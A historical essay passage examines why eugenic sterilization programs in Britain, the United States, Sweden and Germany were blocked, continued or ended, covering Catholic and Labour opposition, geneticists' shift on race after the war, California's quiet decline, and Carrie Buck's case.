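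Another Labour MP, the doctor Hyacinth Morgan, replied with many arguments, some of them good. He said that the number of defectives seemed to be rising only because doctors had become better at identifying them, and that poverty, malnutrition and infection caused much of what eugenicists blamed on heredity. He doubted that a person whom the law considered mentally incapable could give meaningful consent. He also argued that if the state could maim some people for the benefit of others, it would have no obvious place to stop.

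Morgan's other arguments were poor. He asked how mental deficiency could be increasing if the fittest survive, and he quoted astronomical odds about germ cells that proved nothing. He also described sterilized defectives wandering the country as "a dangerous menace to innocent women and children," and proposed segregating them. He ended by calling the bill "pagan, anti-democratic, anti-Christian, unethical."

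The Commons refused Church permission to introduce his bill by 167 votes to 89, so MPs never saw its text. Hansen and King attribute the defeat to Labour's view of sterilization as a concealed class war, and they describe the party as consistently opposed. However, Labour MPs voted on both sides. Several Labour cabinet ministers voted against the bill, including the foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, while his son William, also a Labour MP, voted for it. So did Labour's Ellen Wilkinson and the future Conservative prime minister Anthony Eden. Fewer than half of all MPs voted.

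Aylward and McGuire argue in *Defective data* that this defeat in Parliament significantly changed the campaign's tactics. The Eugenics Society turned to civil servants and sympathetic professional bodies, and in 1932 it got an official inquiry. Sir Laurence Brock, the senior civil servant who chaired it, regularly supported the Society. Ronald Fisher, who sat on the inquiry, had advised the Society on drafting its bill.

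The Brock Committee held 36 meetings, heard 60 witnesses and reported in 1934. It unanimously recommended that Parliament legalize voluntary sterilization for people with mental defects or a history of mental disorder, people with serious physical disabilities they could pass on, and likely carriers of mental defect or disorder. Two doctors would have to recommend each operation, and the health minister would have to approve it.

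The committee had also commissioned new research, in which local authorities traced 8,841 children of 3,733 mentally defective parents. More than a fifth of the children had died, and about 40 percent of the survivors aged 7 to 13 were defective or backward. The figures did not show how much of this was due to heredity and how much to growing up in such a home. Hugh Molson, a Conservative MP who presented them to the Commons in February 1934, admitted this but said it made no difference, because such people should not be bringing up children anyway. Fred Butler had used the same argument to justify sterilizing patients in California.

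Molson had asked the House to support the committee's recommendation, but Hansard (1934) shows that his seconder had barely started speaking when, at half past seven, the House moved on to other business without a vote. The law was also unclear. The Spectator's *The Sterilization Bill* had stated in 1931 that sterilizing even a willing patient was illegal except for medical reasons, but Molson told MPs that nobody knew, because no court had ever decided the question.

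The decision now lay with the health minister, Sir Hilton Young. He had tried to win votes for a motion in favor of sterilization in January 1934. But in May 1935, when a delegation from local authorities, mental hospitals and sterilization campaigners brought him a draft bill, he put them off. He admitted that the committee had persuaded him of the "desirability" of its proposals, but said that its report had won new supporters while leaving "the old opposition unshaken," and that this opposition was generally religious. His officials advised him to assure the delegation that ministers were giving the matter their active attention, which Hansen and King interpret to mean that little would happen.

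Young is strong evidence for social correction. He had considered the experts' case and accepted it, so his own reflection would have led him to legalize eugenic sterilization. He was stopped by the expected reaction of people who rejected it. Catholics were a small part of the British population, but they were allied with the labor movement. The Conservatives, who dominated the government, also depended on working-class votes.

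The reason Young gave the delegation may not have been his real one. He also cited general unease among a public that thought sterilization meant "cutting people up," and by 1935 events in Germany were making the cause harder to defend. But German policy can't explain the 1931 vote, which took place before the Nazis came to power.

### The Mental Deficiency Act

The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 allowed British authorities to confine people certified as mentally defective, in some cases for most of their lives. This is hard to reconcile with Hansen and King's statement that Britain adopted no eugenic policies.

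The Act grew out of one of three official inquiries the government set up after the Boer War, when the army rejected a worrying number of volunteers as unfit. *'It would be very much better if they never had children'* (2021), an Oxford thesis, compares their results. The inquiries into physical deterioration and the poor laws heard from eugenicists but were unconvinced. The Royal Commission on the Care and Control of the Feeble-Minded, which reported in 1908, accepted eugenic ideas about the cause of the problem and its solution.

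The thesis attributes the difference partly to British liberalism. Eugenicists were asking the state to interfere with individual freedom, which ordinarily counted heavily against them. They persuaded the commissioners that the feeble-minded were an exception to liberal rules, but could not persuade them that the poor or the unemployed were.

Many of the Act's supporters wanted to protect vulnerable people from neglect, so it was not purely eugenic. But an institution that keeps men and women apart prevents them from having children as effectively as surgery, for as long as they stay. In 1931 Church told the Commons that institutions for mental defectives held about 25,000 people, and that the official committee whose figures he was using wanted 100,000 places in total.

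Morgan was therefore proposing to expand the segregation of defectives that Britain already practised. Opponents of the sterilization bill prevented the operations, but many of these opponents agreed with Church that other people should decide whether a defective had children. The bill's defeat did not obviously leave the people concerned better off. In California and Sweden, people often had to be sterilized before they could leave an institution. A British woman with the same diagnosis might avoid sterilization but be confined for life.

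### Governors, courts and the Catholic campaign in the United States

American legislators risked little by voting for sterilization because the people it affected were mostly poor and powerless and did not vote, as Hansen and King (2013) point out in *The Eugenicists' First Throw*. Superintendents of institutions wanted the laws and found friendly legislators to introduce them. Governors sometimes vetoed the bills out of conviction, as Pennypacker seems to have done. But Hansen and King argue that governors mostly considered whether approving a sterilization law would hurt them politically, and that it did so only where the Catholic Church opposed it.

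In the early years, the courts were a more effective obstacle. *A Human Being, and Not a Mere Social Factor* (Leon, 2004), a study of Catholic strategy in the 1920s, reports that opponents successfully challenged seven state laws between 1913 and 1918. In 1913 the New Jersey Supreme Court struck down a law that Woodrow Wilson had signed as governor. Surgeons had not yet operated on anyone under it.

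But these rulings often depended on how the law was written, and legislators could fix that by redrafting it. Toner and colleagues note that challenges to procedure, such as a failure to notify patients or let them confront witnesses, succeeded most often. A New York court objected in 1918 that the state's law applied only to people in institutions and so treated them unequally. A legislature could satisfy that objection by sterilizing people outside institutions too. A court struck down Michigan's law in 1918, but the state passed a new one in 1923 and kept it. After the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, opponents had to stop new bills in the legislatures.

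Catholics were the only large group organized to oppose eugenics, though the Church's position took time to settle. When Catholic theologians debated vasectomy in an American journal in 1910 and 1911, some condemned it as a grave mutilation that only a threat to life could justify, while others thought the state could impose it on criminals with hereditary defects. VoegelinView's *The Origins and Development of Catholic Opposition to Eugenics* describes how Thomas Gerrard, a British priest who opposed legalizing sterilization, still found much in eugenics that was "in harmony with Catholic principles." The American theologian Charles Bruehl attacked sterilization in 1928 but did not object to the aim of improving the human race. He approved of segregating the most severely affected people so that they could not marry.

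The most influential American critic was John Ryan, a priest and theologian who made his name by arguing for a living wage. In 1916 he wrote that "the welfare of the race" was either an empty abstraction or a name for the welfare of "the fortunate majority," who did not want to pay for the care of people considered defective. After the Supreme Court's ruling, he asked why, if inconvenience to society was a good reason to sterilize "imbeciles," the state should not also sterilize Black people, Mexicans, or anyone else the elite found inconvenient. His question challenged the ranking of human beings, which most reformers within eugenics had left in place.

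Catholics had already campaigned against sterilization in Ohio in the spring of 1927, when the state senate was considering two bills, one aimed at people about to marry and the other at people in institutions. The National Council of Catholic Men met the governor, asked the state's bishops to send medical experts to the legislature and circulated a bulletin on the bills' legal, medical and moral faults. The bishop of Cleveland wrote to legislators on behalf of 700,000 Catholics. Both bills had failed by mid-April. Leon has no doubt that the campaign contributed, although nobody can say what the legislature would have done without it.

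On the last day of 1930, Pope Pius XI ended the theologians' disagreement with *Casti Connubii*, an encyclical on Christian marriage. He declared that "Public magistrates have no direct power over the bodies of their subjects" and that the state could not damage the body of a person who had committed no crime, for eugenic or any other reasons. Ryan then rewrote a pamphlet to tell Catholic legislators and surgeons that they could not support or carry out sterilization laws.

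It is harder to measure how much difference all this made. A little over half of the country's 18.6 million Catholics lived in Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Going by Leon's lists, none of those six states had a valid sterilization law in 1927. Twenty of the other 31 states outside the former Confederacy did. (It makes sense to leave out the South, which had few Catholics but came late to sterilization for reasons of its own.)

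A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but religion may not have caused it. The six states were also large and industrial, and had many immigrants, whose votes politicians wanted. Sizable Catholic populations did not stop California, Connecticut, Michigan and Wisconsin from passing laws, though most of these states did so before Catholics had a national organization to oppose them.

In the most formal test, Toner and colleagues modeled how various factors affected a state's chance of passing its first sterilization law in any given year between 1900 and 1940. States with what political scientists call a "moralistic" culture, in which people expect government to promote the common good, were much more likely to pass one, but religion made no clear difference.

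However, their measure of religion combined all denominations, so it can't show what Catholics did. They also wrongly coded Pennsylvania as having adopted the sterilization law that Pennypacker vetoed, and Connecticut as never having had one. Their result therefore provides almost no evidence about Catholic opposition, and the cruder comparison of states is better.

The campaign did not stop eugenic sterilization nationally. The total number of people sterilized in American institutions rose from 8,515 at the end of 1927 to 38,087 in 1941.

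Leon observes that scientists such as Raymond Pearl and Herbert Jennings attacked eugenics in public but had no constituency behind them, which helps explain why criticism from inside the movement had so little effect. Legislators acted on the scientists' criticism only when Catholic organizations, which had millions of members and therefore votes, took it up. Ryan, for example, quoted Jennings on how bad conditions could produce the same effects as bad heredity.

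### Outsiders within science

Outsiders also changed science by joining it. In *The Retreat of Scientific Racism*, Barkan (1991) traces how leading biologists and anthropologists in Britain and the United States abandoned the claim that science supported racial hierarchy. He argues that women, Jews and leftists, who entered these fields between the wars with a more egalitarian outlook, drove the change. Examples include Franz Boas, a Jewish immigrant from Germany, and Hermann Muller, a socialist.

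If Barkan is right, some of what looks like scientists correcting themselves was a change in who the scientists were. Brigham and Goddard did change their minds, but a field can also reverse its position without persuading many of its older members if enough newcomers never held the old view.

According to an admiring *Library Journal* review quoted by Barkan's publisher, Barkan shows that politics and social change prompted the shift as much as new science did. But Barkan also holds that the newcomers were as influenced by the events of their time as the scientists they replaced. If politics influenced both groups, replacing one with the other does not guarantee a better answer. The best reply to this objection is that the newcomers still had to make their case with evidence their opponents could check.

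Another objection is that the categories are too broad. Jennings and William Castle turned against racial eugenics without being outsiders in any of Barkan's senses. Being an outsider also didn't stop people from supporting eugenics. Muller wanted a socialist version, and some feminists and rabbis supported the movement. Perhaps people are most likely to notice the fault in a ranking when it puts people like them near the bottom.

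Eugenicists gave up much of their position on race but little on mental deficiency, perhaps because Jewish scientists could test and publicly dispute the claim that Jews were inferior. People labeled feebleminded and held in institutions such as the Sonoma State Home did not become geneticists, so they always depended on others to argue for them.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A defender of internal reflection can accept all of this and still object that these opponents did not really correct anything, because Catholics were following their doctrine and Labour MPs were defending their class. They were right about sterilization, but they might have opposed it just as firmly if it had been a good idea. A legislator who knows that a bishop will condemn every sterilization bill learns nothing about the merits of a particular bill when the bishop condemns it.

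Some of the Catholic case fits this description. Ryan argued that contraception is sinful because it frustrates the purpose of the reproductive faculty, which is to produce children. Theologians extended the argument to sterilization, where it applies equally to a girl whom the state sterilizes against her will and to an exhausted mother of eight who asks for the operation, though only the girl is a victim of eugenics. Strict Catholic doctrine would also have barred sterilization for the many Swedish women who wanted it.

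Judging by their correspondence, Catholic opponents of eugenics did not always use in public the arguments that had convinced them. When a Catholic women's leader in New Jersey asked how to testify against a bill in 1926, John Burke, who ran the bishops' national office in Washington, advised her to rely on the science. Catholic authority, he wrote, "is only an opinion to those outside the Church." His office later commissioned a pamphlet from a Jewish superintendent, partly because a non-Catholic would be more persuasive.

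But an argument can be sound whatever the motives of the person making it. One study Catholics circulated was by Walter Fernald, who had run a large Massachusetts institution. He had followed 646 people who left it without being sterilized and found that few of them married or had children, contrary to what eugenicists predicted. When Burke's staff looked for critical research, they discovered that almost everyone who studied sterilization was committed to it. Catholics, unlike eugenicists, had a reason to look for Fernald's results and show them to legislators.

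Doctrine also did not dictate opposition to eugenics from the start, or the theologians of 1911 would not have disagreed. Halliday Sutherland, a British doctor and prominent Catholic critic of eugenics, opposed it before he converted. *Dr Halliday Sutherland's religious journey* (2026), on a website devoted to him, traces his opposition to his work on tuberculosis and cites a historian who thinks the Church's stand against eugenics drew him to Catholicism. The site is partisan, but at least some people may have joined the Catholic opposition because they already saw what was wrong with eugenics.

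Class interest was even more closely connected to the error. Eugenicists kept mistaking the effects of poverty for bad heredity, and people who knew the poor or had been poor themselves were best placed to notice. Morgan pointed out that hemophilia, a plainly hereditary bleeding disease, ran through the royal families of Europe, yet he had never heard an expert recommend sterilizing them. His debating point was also a fair test of whether eugenicists were really concerned with heredity, though few of them seem to have applied it to themselves.

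The objection is right about some of the Catholic doctrine and mostly wrong about the rest of the opposition. But correction by outsiders still depends on luck, because they stop an error only when it happens to offend their principles or threaten their interests, and when they have enough power to stop it. American unions were defending workers, as Labour was, when they helped bring about the immigration quotas that eugenicists wanted. In Britain, the alliance that blocked sterilization objected little to confinement, and Parliament did not replace the Mental Deficiency Act until 1959.

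## What the war and Nazi Germany changed

The critics of the 1920s and 1930s blocked some sterilization laws but changed few minds. Many people believe that the war discredited and ended eugenics, because news of the Nazi death camps showed the world where ranking human beings could lead. If they are right, the war is the most powerful example of social correction in the history of eugenics.

Revulsion at the Nazis changed what scientists were willing to publish about race, but it had much less effect on sterilization. North Carolina and Sweden both sterilized more people each year around 1950 than they had before the war. California's program, the largest in the United States, collapsed soon afterwards, but nobody involved seems to have cited Nazi Germany as a reason.

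### Geneticists reverse themselves on race

The best evidence for the common story concerns *race crossing*, the geneticists' term for people of different races having children together. In the 1910s and 1920s, leading American geneticists warned that it was biologically dangerous. Edward East of Harvard, one of the most respected, argued in 1919 that natural selection had fitted each race's physical and mental qualities together over hundreds of generations, and that crossing very different races would break up these combinations. Biologists called this feared result "disharmony."

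In *Geneticists and the Biology of Race Crossing*, the historian Provine (1973) traced how British and American geneticists came to say, by about 1950, that race crossing did no harm. During the 1930s they stopped condemning crosses between very different races and said that nobody knew the effects. During and just after the war, they began to say that such crosses were at worst harmless.

They had little new data to justify this. A proper study would have taken three human generations, and few geneticists wanted to start one. Provine interviewed or wrote to ten prominent geneticists who had worked on human heredity in those years, and none of them thought new evidence was the main reason for the change. He also considered whether geneticists had changed their minds because they had learned to see races as overlapping populations instead of fixed types, but East and William Castle both already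 saw races that way and still disagreed about race crossing.

Provine concluded that the most important cause was educated people's revulsion at Nazi race doctrine and the murders it was used to justify. He wrote that geneticists "did revise their biology to fit their feelings of revulsion."

Ten people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier are a weak source. Still, it is somewhat informative that none of the ten said evidence had persuaded them, since scientists usually like to think it did.

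If Provine is right, revulsion at the Nazis corrected the geneticists' published views without giving them any reason to think those views were false. The new position turned out to be sound. In the 1960s, researchers conducting a large study in Hawaii found that mixed parentage had no significant effect on birth weight, malformations or infant deaths. But geneticists had adopted the position before they could know this, and revulsion would have pushed them just as hard toward a false conclusion.

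### How much the evidence did

In *Geneticists and Race*, Provine (1986) gives a fuller account that also credits a better understanding of how genes and environment interact, and assigns scientific evidence a larger role. In 1928 and 1929, researchers published studies of mixed-race families in Hawaii, Canada, the mainland United States and Pitcairn Island, where descendants of the *Bounty* mutineers lived. The studies gave little support to the idea that race crossing caused physical disharmony, meaning badly matched bodies. Charles Davenport, who thought he had found some cases in Jamaica, admitted that his data were meager. Castle attacked his conclusions in 1930, drawing partly on experiments with rabbits. By the late 1930s, few geneticists still feared that race crossing would produce such disharmony.

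This qualifies the 1973 article a good deal for the 1930s, when geneticists had evidence for giving up their most confident warnings, but it does much less to explain what happened next. East, who had given the loudest of those warnings, died in 1938, and no other geneticist took them up. That same year the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, a severe critic of Nazi race theory, still wrote that a proper study of race crossing would take generations and that nobody was entitled to be dogmatic until it was done. Nobody had done such a study by 1951, yet that year an international committee that included Haldane announced that there was "no evidence" that race mixture was biologically harmful. The two statements are strictly compatible, but between 1938 and 1951 scientists went from treating their ignorance as a reason for caution to treating it as a reason for reassurance.

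Farber (2003), in *Race-mixing and science in the United States*, thinks historians have given science too little credit. He argues that Franz Boas's anthropology and Theodosius Dobzhansky's work on evolution changed how scientists understood race and supplied arguments against racism. Farber's account of where these arguments came from need not conflict with Provine's explanation of why so many geneticists became willing to use them when they did.

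The timing suggests they needed some prompting. Waldinger (1975) searched American books, magazines and the New York Times for a student paper, *Perspectives on Nazi Racism*, and found that most prominent American geneticists said nothing in public about Nazi race doctrine. Even Dobzhansky, who had strong convictions about racial equality, would not address it directly. Anthropologists were much more outspoken, but only three major American scientific organizations officially condemned Nazi racism. By the Nazis' own estimates, German surgeons had sterilized more than 130,000 people by the end of 1935, but this evidently did not provoke the revulsion that Provine describes.

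### What geneticists still believed

Geneticists changed what they published about race more than what they believed. Franklin Shull stated flatly in his 1926 textbook that Black people were mentally inferior to white people. He left the sentence unchanged in the 1938 edition, and that year he also suggested investigating immigrants' families for hidden defects. In 1947 he replaced the sentence with a passage that dismissed estimates of racial worth as rationalizations by people who hoped to gain from them.

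The new passage said that races "unquestionably differ" in their mental abilities. Shull had kept his belief in racial differences but given up ranking the races. This was still an improvement, because the ranking had served to justify treating people badly.

An attempt by UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and scientific agency, to fight racism with scientific facts showed how common this position was. Social scientists wrote its first statement on race, in 1950, and geneticists objected strongly. In 1951 a second committee, which included geneticists, wrote that there was no scientific basis for believing that races differed in their innate capacity for intellectual development. UNESCO sent this version to 106 geneticists and physical anthropologists. Of the 80 who replied, 23 accepted it, 26 generally agreed with it but not with every detail, and 31 disagreed strongly.

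UNESCO printed the objections in *The Race Concept* (1952). One came from Hermann Muller, who in 1932 had told a eugenics congress that there was no scientific basis for ranking races. He now said that since races differed visibly in their bodies, it would be strange if they did not also differ somewhat in inherited mental traits. He added that most geneticists agreed with him, and Provine thinks he was right about that. Muller also insisted that such differences could not justify prejudice.

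The argument over the UNESCO statement led to some reflection. The geneticist Walter Landauer wrote to his friend Leslie Dunn, who was drafting the statement, that ethical values could never be derived from scientific data. Landauer said his ethical standards would not change even if someone proved that genes for certain mental traits were unequally distributed. Dunn came to agree, but he failed to get UNESCO to change the statement's basic argument.

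The Genetics Society of America made the same mistake in the 1970s, when it drafted a resolution that based its case against racism on the lack of evidence for racial differences in intelligence. One member, Norman Horowitz, pointed out that this argument would fail if such evidence appeared. The society rewrote the resolution to say that its members opposed racism out of respect for each individual, whatever the genetic facts, and 94 percent of those who replied signed it.

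Landauer and Horowitz changed their colleagues' minds by argument, so their case is better evidence for internal reflection than most of what eugenicists did before the war. The war had made geneticists want to defend equality, but they had to work out for themselves that equality did not depend on genetics.

Landauer's principle would also protect a woman with a low intelligence score from sterilization, whether or not her condition was hereditary. But UNESCO had asked its experts about race, and they finished their statement in June 1951. That February, North Carolina's eugenics board had authorized 42 sterilizations, a monthly record, according to a local newspaper report in the archive DigitalNC.

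### American admirers of the German law

Few American eugenicists saw Germany's 1933 sterilization law as a warning. Some felt, with reason, that the Germans had learned from them. The financier E. S. Gosney and the biologist Paul Popenoe had been publicizing California's sterilizations abroad, including in Germany, since the 1920s, and the Nazis cited California's program as a success when they began their own. Kühl (1994) documents in *The Nazi Connection* how American eugenicists went on to support Nazi race policy.

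In 1935 the New York Times reported that the American eugenicist C. G. Campbell thought Hitler's racial policy promised to be "epochal in racial history." *How Sympathy Struck* (Shams, 2026), a student paper on the newspaper's coverage, quotes this and several similar reports.

Shams nevertheless defends the common story. She argues that Americans who read about "feebleminded" or "incurable" victims were unmoved because they did not imagine themselves in those categories. In her account, detailed reports of the mass murder of Jews later aroused their sympathy, and their hatred of the Nazis spread to eugenics, which the Nazis had used to explain their actions.

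This plausibly explains how the word "eugenics" got its bad name. But if readers had felt little for the "feebleminded" in 1934, it is not clear that their sympathy for murdered Jews in 1945 helped a teenage girl in an Oregon institution. Even the word stayed in use longer than one might expect. Shams found almost no mention of Nazi Germany in the American Eugenics Society's journal between the end of the war and 1953, and the journal did not become *Social Biology* until 1969.

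### Sterilization after 1945

Wilds (2019) gives a more specific version of the common story in her history thesis, *And the North Carolina Morons Lived*. She says that association with Nazi abuses led many American states to end their eugenics programs, and that North Carolina was a rare exception.

The dates make it doubtful that the war ended eugenic sterilization in the United States. According to WFAE (2011), a North Carolina radio station, most states stopped between the mid-1950s and the early 1960s, ten years or more after the world learned about the Nazi camps, and Virginia continued until 1979. The war may still have contributed, but a delay that long leaves room for many other causes.

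*Who Were Sterilized by the State?* (Cambridge University Press, 2013), which describes a book by the political scientists Randall Hansen and Desmond King, says that eugenic sterilization increased in the United States after the war. This was true of some states but probably not of the country as a whole. The national totals for 1927, 1941 and 1964 come from different sources, but they imply an average of roughly 2,100 sterilizations a year from 1928 to 1941 and 1,100 a year from 1942 to 1964. Even at the lower rate, two-fifths of the reported operations took place after 1941.

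North Carolina's sterilization program started slowly, partly because the Depression left southern states short of money, but it grew quickly after the war. In *Eugenics/Sexual Sterilizations in North Carolina*, Kaelber puts the peak at 704 operations in the two years from 1950 to 1952. Carolina Public Press cites a state foundation's finding that about 70 percent of the program's 7,600 sterilizations took place between 1946 and 1968.

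Wilds attributes most of this growth to the Human Betterment League, which wealthy and professional people in Winston-Salem founded in 1947. It promoted sterilization with brochures, lectures, films and lobbying. Kaelber emphasizes welfare and race more. The state allowed social workers to petition for the sterilization of people living at home, and the share of patients who were not in institutions rose from 23 percent in 1937–1951 to 76 percent in 1952–1966. The share who were Black rose from 23 percent in the 1930s and 1940s to 64 percent in 1964–1966. Officials threatened to cut off some families' benefits unless they agreed to the operation.

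These explanations are compatible. In both, the people promoting sterilization in North Carolina were worried about the cost of relief and about who was having children in their own state. They do not seem to have thought that events in Germany had much to do with them.

Sweden was neutral in the war, so it had no defeat to explain and no enemy whose crimes it could contrast with its own conduct. BioEdge (2025), quoting the Washington Post, reports 235 sterilizations in 1935, 800 in 1941 and about 2,000 a year from the late 1940s into the 1950s. The increase followed a 1941 law that extended sterilization to people whose behavior officials considered antisocial.

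Not all of these operations were forced, and Wennerberg, in *Sterilization and Propaganda*, criticizes foreign journalists who reported that they all were. But coercion remained dominant in Sweden for about ten years after Germany's defeat.

Swedes could easily believe that their program had nothing in common with Germany's. According to TheCollector's *Eugenics after the Nazis?*, leading scientists maintained that Scandinavian eugenics was fundamentally different and therefore needed no reform. The state inquiry, 1997 års steriliseringsutredning, notes that Sweden's 1941 law was voluntary on paper, although many of the people who formally applied or consented were under pressure to do so. The law's voluntary wording probably made the two programs easier to tell apart, because the German statute provided for compulsion.

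| Place | Period | Sterilizations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 1950–1952 | 704 in two years | Kaelber |
| North Carolina | 1963 | About 250 | Kaelber |
| North Carolina | 1973 | 6 | Kaelber |
| Sweden | 1935 | 235 | BioEdge |
| Sweden | 1941 | 800 | BioEdge |
| Sweden | Late 1940s into the 1950s | About 2,000 a year | BioEdge |
| California | 1909–1950 | 18,792 | Wellerstein |
| California | 1960 | Fewer than 6 | Wellerstein |

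### New reasons for the same operation

After 1945, American and Canadian campaigners for sterilization, and the superintendents of homes for the "feebleminded," changed their arguments to avoid being associated with Nazi eugenics. They said less about improving the race and more about rights, including the rights of the unborn child. Hansen and King documented this change using archives and interviews.

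The Human Betterment League, for example, placed an advertisement in a student newspaper recommending "selective sterilization" as a safe way to protect children from being born to "insane or feebleminded parents." Later campaigners presented sterilization as a way to reduce welfare dependency and then world population growth. According to INDY Week, Julius Paul, a researcher at an army medical center, gathered evidence in the 1960s that Americans were not rejecting eugenics, contrary to what people supposed.

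The advocates responded to outside pressure by changing only how they argued. Ruth Morris's father committed her to an Oregon institution in 1957, when she was 13, because he thought she needed an education. The state sterilized her under a eugenic law, and a more tactful justification would not have helped her.

Some of the postwar justifications also predated Nazi rule, so it would be wrong to call them all a disguise. Fred Butler was already arguing in 1930 that his patients at Sonoma would make bad parents. Fred Clark, who ran Stockton State Hospital until 1929, said that sterilization prevented mental breakdowns after childbirth. He also believed that vasectomy improved men's minds by making their bodies absorb testicular secretions. Wellerstein quotes Gosney and Popenoe's verdict that men felt rejuvenated when they had paid for rejuvenation.

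Doctors therefore had several reasons to sterilize, most of which did not depend on eugenics. When eugenics became an embarrassment, they could stop mentioning it and rely on their other reasons. California's mental hygiene department did roughly this in its report for 1950–1952. The department noted that people interested in eugenics had been asking about its sterilization policy, then assured readers that its doctors were mainly concerned with the benefit to the patient.

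### How California stopped

California sterilized more than 20,000 people, nearly a third of the reported American total. Harry Laughlin, who wanted doctors to have no choice, complained that the state's law contained the word "may" seven times. Superintendents were free to decide, and the number of sterilizations varied widely between institutions. By 1950 Sonoma had sterilized 5,530 people, while Camarillo State Hospital, which had more patients than any other by the 1940s, had sterilized 58.

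By the 1940s the approval procedure was quick. The superintendent filled in a standard form with boxes for the patient's diagnosis, and the state department could approve it the day it arrived. One surviving form, for a married woman at Patton State Hospital, is dated June 14, 1945, about five weeks after Germany surrendered. The state's director of institutions approved it.

The number of sterilizations in California was already dropping when it fell by 80 percent between 1951 and 1952, and it never recovered. Wellerstein found no sign that anyone in those years compared the state's hospitals to Nazi Germany, or even questioned the state's right to sterilize people. We would expect such criticism if the common story were true of California. Nobody took credit for ending sterilization or seems to have noticed that it had ended.

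He attributes the fall mainly to changes in who ran the hospitals and how. Butler retired in 1949, when Sonoma was performing 53 percent of the state's sterilizations, and no other superintendent was as enthusiastic. Younger doctors were also less inclined to blame mental illness on heredity. When Butler went back to give a talk on sterilization a year or two later, psychologists, social workers and some physicians disagreed with him.

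Butler's departure cannot explain the whole fall. Even if Sonoma had stopped sterilizing people the day he left, the state's total would have dropped by only about half. The steepest fall also came two years after he left, so something must have changed at the other hospitals.

The hospitals lost much of their independence. Governor Earl Warren had toured the old asylums and found them so appalling that, he later said, he did not sleep peacefully for over a month. He wanted modern hospitals and thought the superintendents had too much autonomy. In 1949 he brought in Frank Tallman to run California's mental hygiene department. Tallman came from Ohio, which had never had a sterilization law. He considered the superintendents "foot-draggers" and began bringing them under central control.

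A revised sterilization law in 1951 was a small part of this reform. It required the state to notify patients and their families, provided for hearings and appeals, and removed "sex perversion" and syphilis from the grounds for sterilization. Superintendents could still legally request operations much as before, but Tallman's department privately doubted their judgment and now wanted far more documentation of why a patient needed the operation and whether anyone had consented.

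The press paid almost no attention to the new law. The Sacramento Bee summarized it in a single entry in its smallest type. The Los Angeles Times ran a similar notice and, the same day, gave a more prominent headline to a local official who wanted sex criminals locked up, sterilized or otherwise controlled.

North Carolina shows that extra paperwork alone would not have ended such a large program. From 1933 its law also provided for notice, a hearing and an appeal, and a central board reviewed every case, yet Kaelber reports that the board approved more than 8,000 sterilizations. The difference was probably in the central officials. North Carolina's board existed to authorize sterilizations, and the League was lobbying for more of them. But Tallman's department regarded sterilization as outdated and of minor importance, and after Butler retired nobody in the system was determined to defend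 it.

Wellerstein's case rests partly on what officials did not write, so the common story could still be right if they were uneasy about Germany but never recorded it. Nobody can know what Tallman privately thought. But in his memo to Warren about the new law, he considered who might object to it and assured the governor that its drafters had taken care not to offend the Catholic Church. If he was worried about comparisons with the Nazis, this would have been a natural place to mention them.

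California is not a good example of internal reflection. Some younger staff had come to doubt that heredity mattered so much, which was a kind of reflection, but there is no evidence that the people in charge decided sterilization was wrong. The department's few public statements still endorsed sterilizing patients for their own good. Warren's moral shock was at the state of the hospitals rather than at sterilization.

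It does not fit social correction well either. Catholics had enough influence to affect how officials drafted the law, but they were not leading a campaign against it, and the victims had no say. Tallman was an outsider to California's hospitals, but he had come to reorganize them, and the sterilizations largely stopped as a side effect. The end of a cruel practice is therefore weak evidence that anybody's values have improved, unless we also know why it ended.

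### What defeat could reach

Critics had been unable to stop Nazi Germany's sterilization program, which ended when Germany's defeat in 1945 removed the government that ran it. The Nazi law required doctors to report patients for sterilization or face a fine, and special courts decided the cases. Most of the operations took place in the law's first four years, so the program was already well past its peak by 1945.

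Defeat did not have this effect everywhere. Japan had fought on Germany's side and lost, yet its legislators passed their eugenic law during the Allied occupation. They evidently did not think the defeat had discredited eugenics.

In the countries that won or stayed out of the war, Germany's defeat could discredit eugenic beliefs only by associating them with the Nazis. This had the most effect on beliefs that people already identified with the Nazis, such as the danger of race crossing, and even then it changed what geneticists published more than what they privately thought. It had little effect on the belief that some people were unfit to be parents. Doctors and welfare officials who held that belief had their own countries' laws and their own reasons to support it, and in some cases they also had signed consent forms.

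Wellerstein dates the widespread American horror at eugenic sterilization to the 1970s, when people had begun to talk about patients' autonomy, women's rights and a right to have children. By then the comparison with Nazi Germany had been available for thirty years, but it could not protect anyone in North Carolina until somebody made it, and the officials who ran the program there had no reason to.

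## What victims changed by testimony and lawsuits

Carrie Buck, a patient at Virginia's Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, challenged her planned eugenic sterilization before the US Supreme Court in 1927. She lost by eight votes to one, and the Colony's superintendent sterilized her that October. Lawsuits by victims did little to change American rules on consent until 1974.

Victims ended few of the large eugenic programs, most of which had shrunk or closed before courts took victims' complaints seriously. They had more influence on the rules about consent, and still more on whether governments admitted wrongdoing. Unlike geneticists and politicians, victims knew what officials had told them before the operation, and their own lives were evidence against the label used to justify it.

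### Carrie Buck's lawyer

Virginia's law gave Buck strong protections on paper, requiring notice to the patient, a guardian, written evidence and a right of appeal. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that officials had followed every step. He concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough," accepting that Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all feebleminded.

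Holmes could accept this because Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had never disputed it. Lombardo (1985), in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, used private letters and the Colony's minutes to show why. Whitehead was a boyhood friend of Aubrey Strode, who had drafted the sterilization law and was defending it in court. Whitehead had also sat on the Colony's board, where he proposed the motions to sterilize patients before Virginia had any law that mentioned the operation. The Colony had recently named a building partly after him, and it paid his fees. In December 1925, while Whitehead was still representing Buck, he and Strode together told the Colony's board that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court.

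Whitehead called no witnesses, though he could easily have found some. Buck had reached the sixth grade, and a teacher had described her conduct and lessons as "very good." The evidence against her daughter Vivian was a remark that the baby, then seven months old, was "not quite normal." Vivian made her school's honor roll before she died at eight.

The state treated Buck's pregnancy outside marriage as a sign that she was defective. She was pregnant because her foster mother's nephew had raped her, and Lombardo argues that her foster parents had her committed to protect the family's reputation. Buck told Lombardo about the rape in December 1982, a month before she died. Geneticists could not have discovered this fact, and her lawyer had not looked for it.

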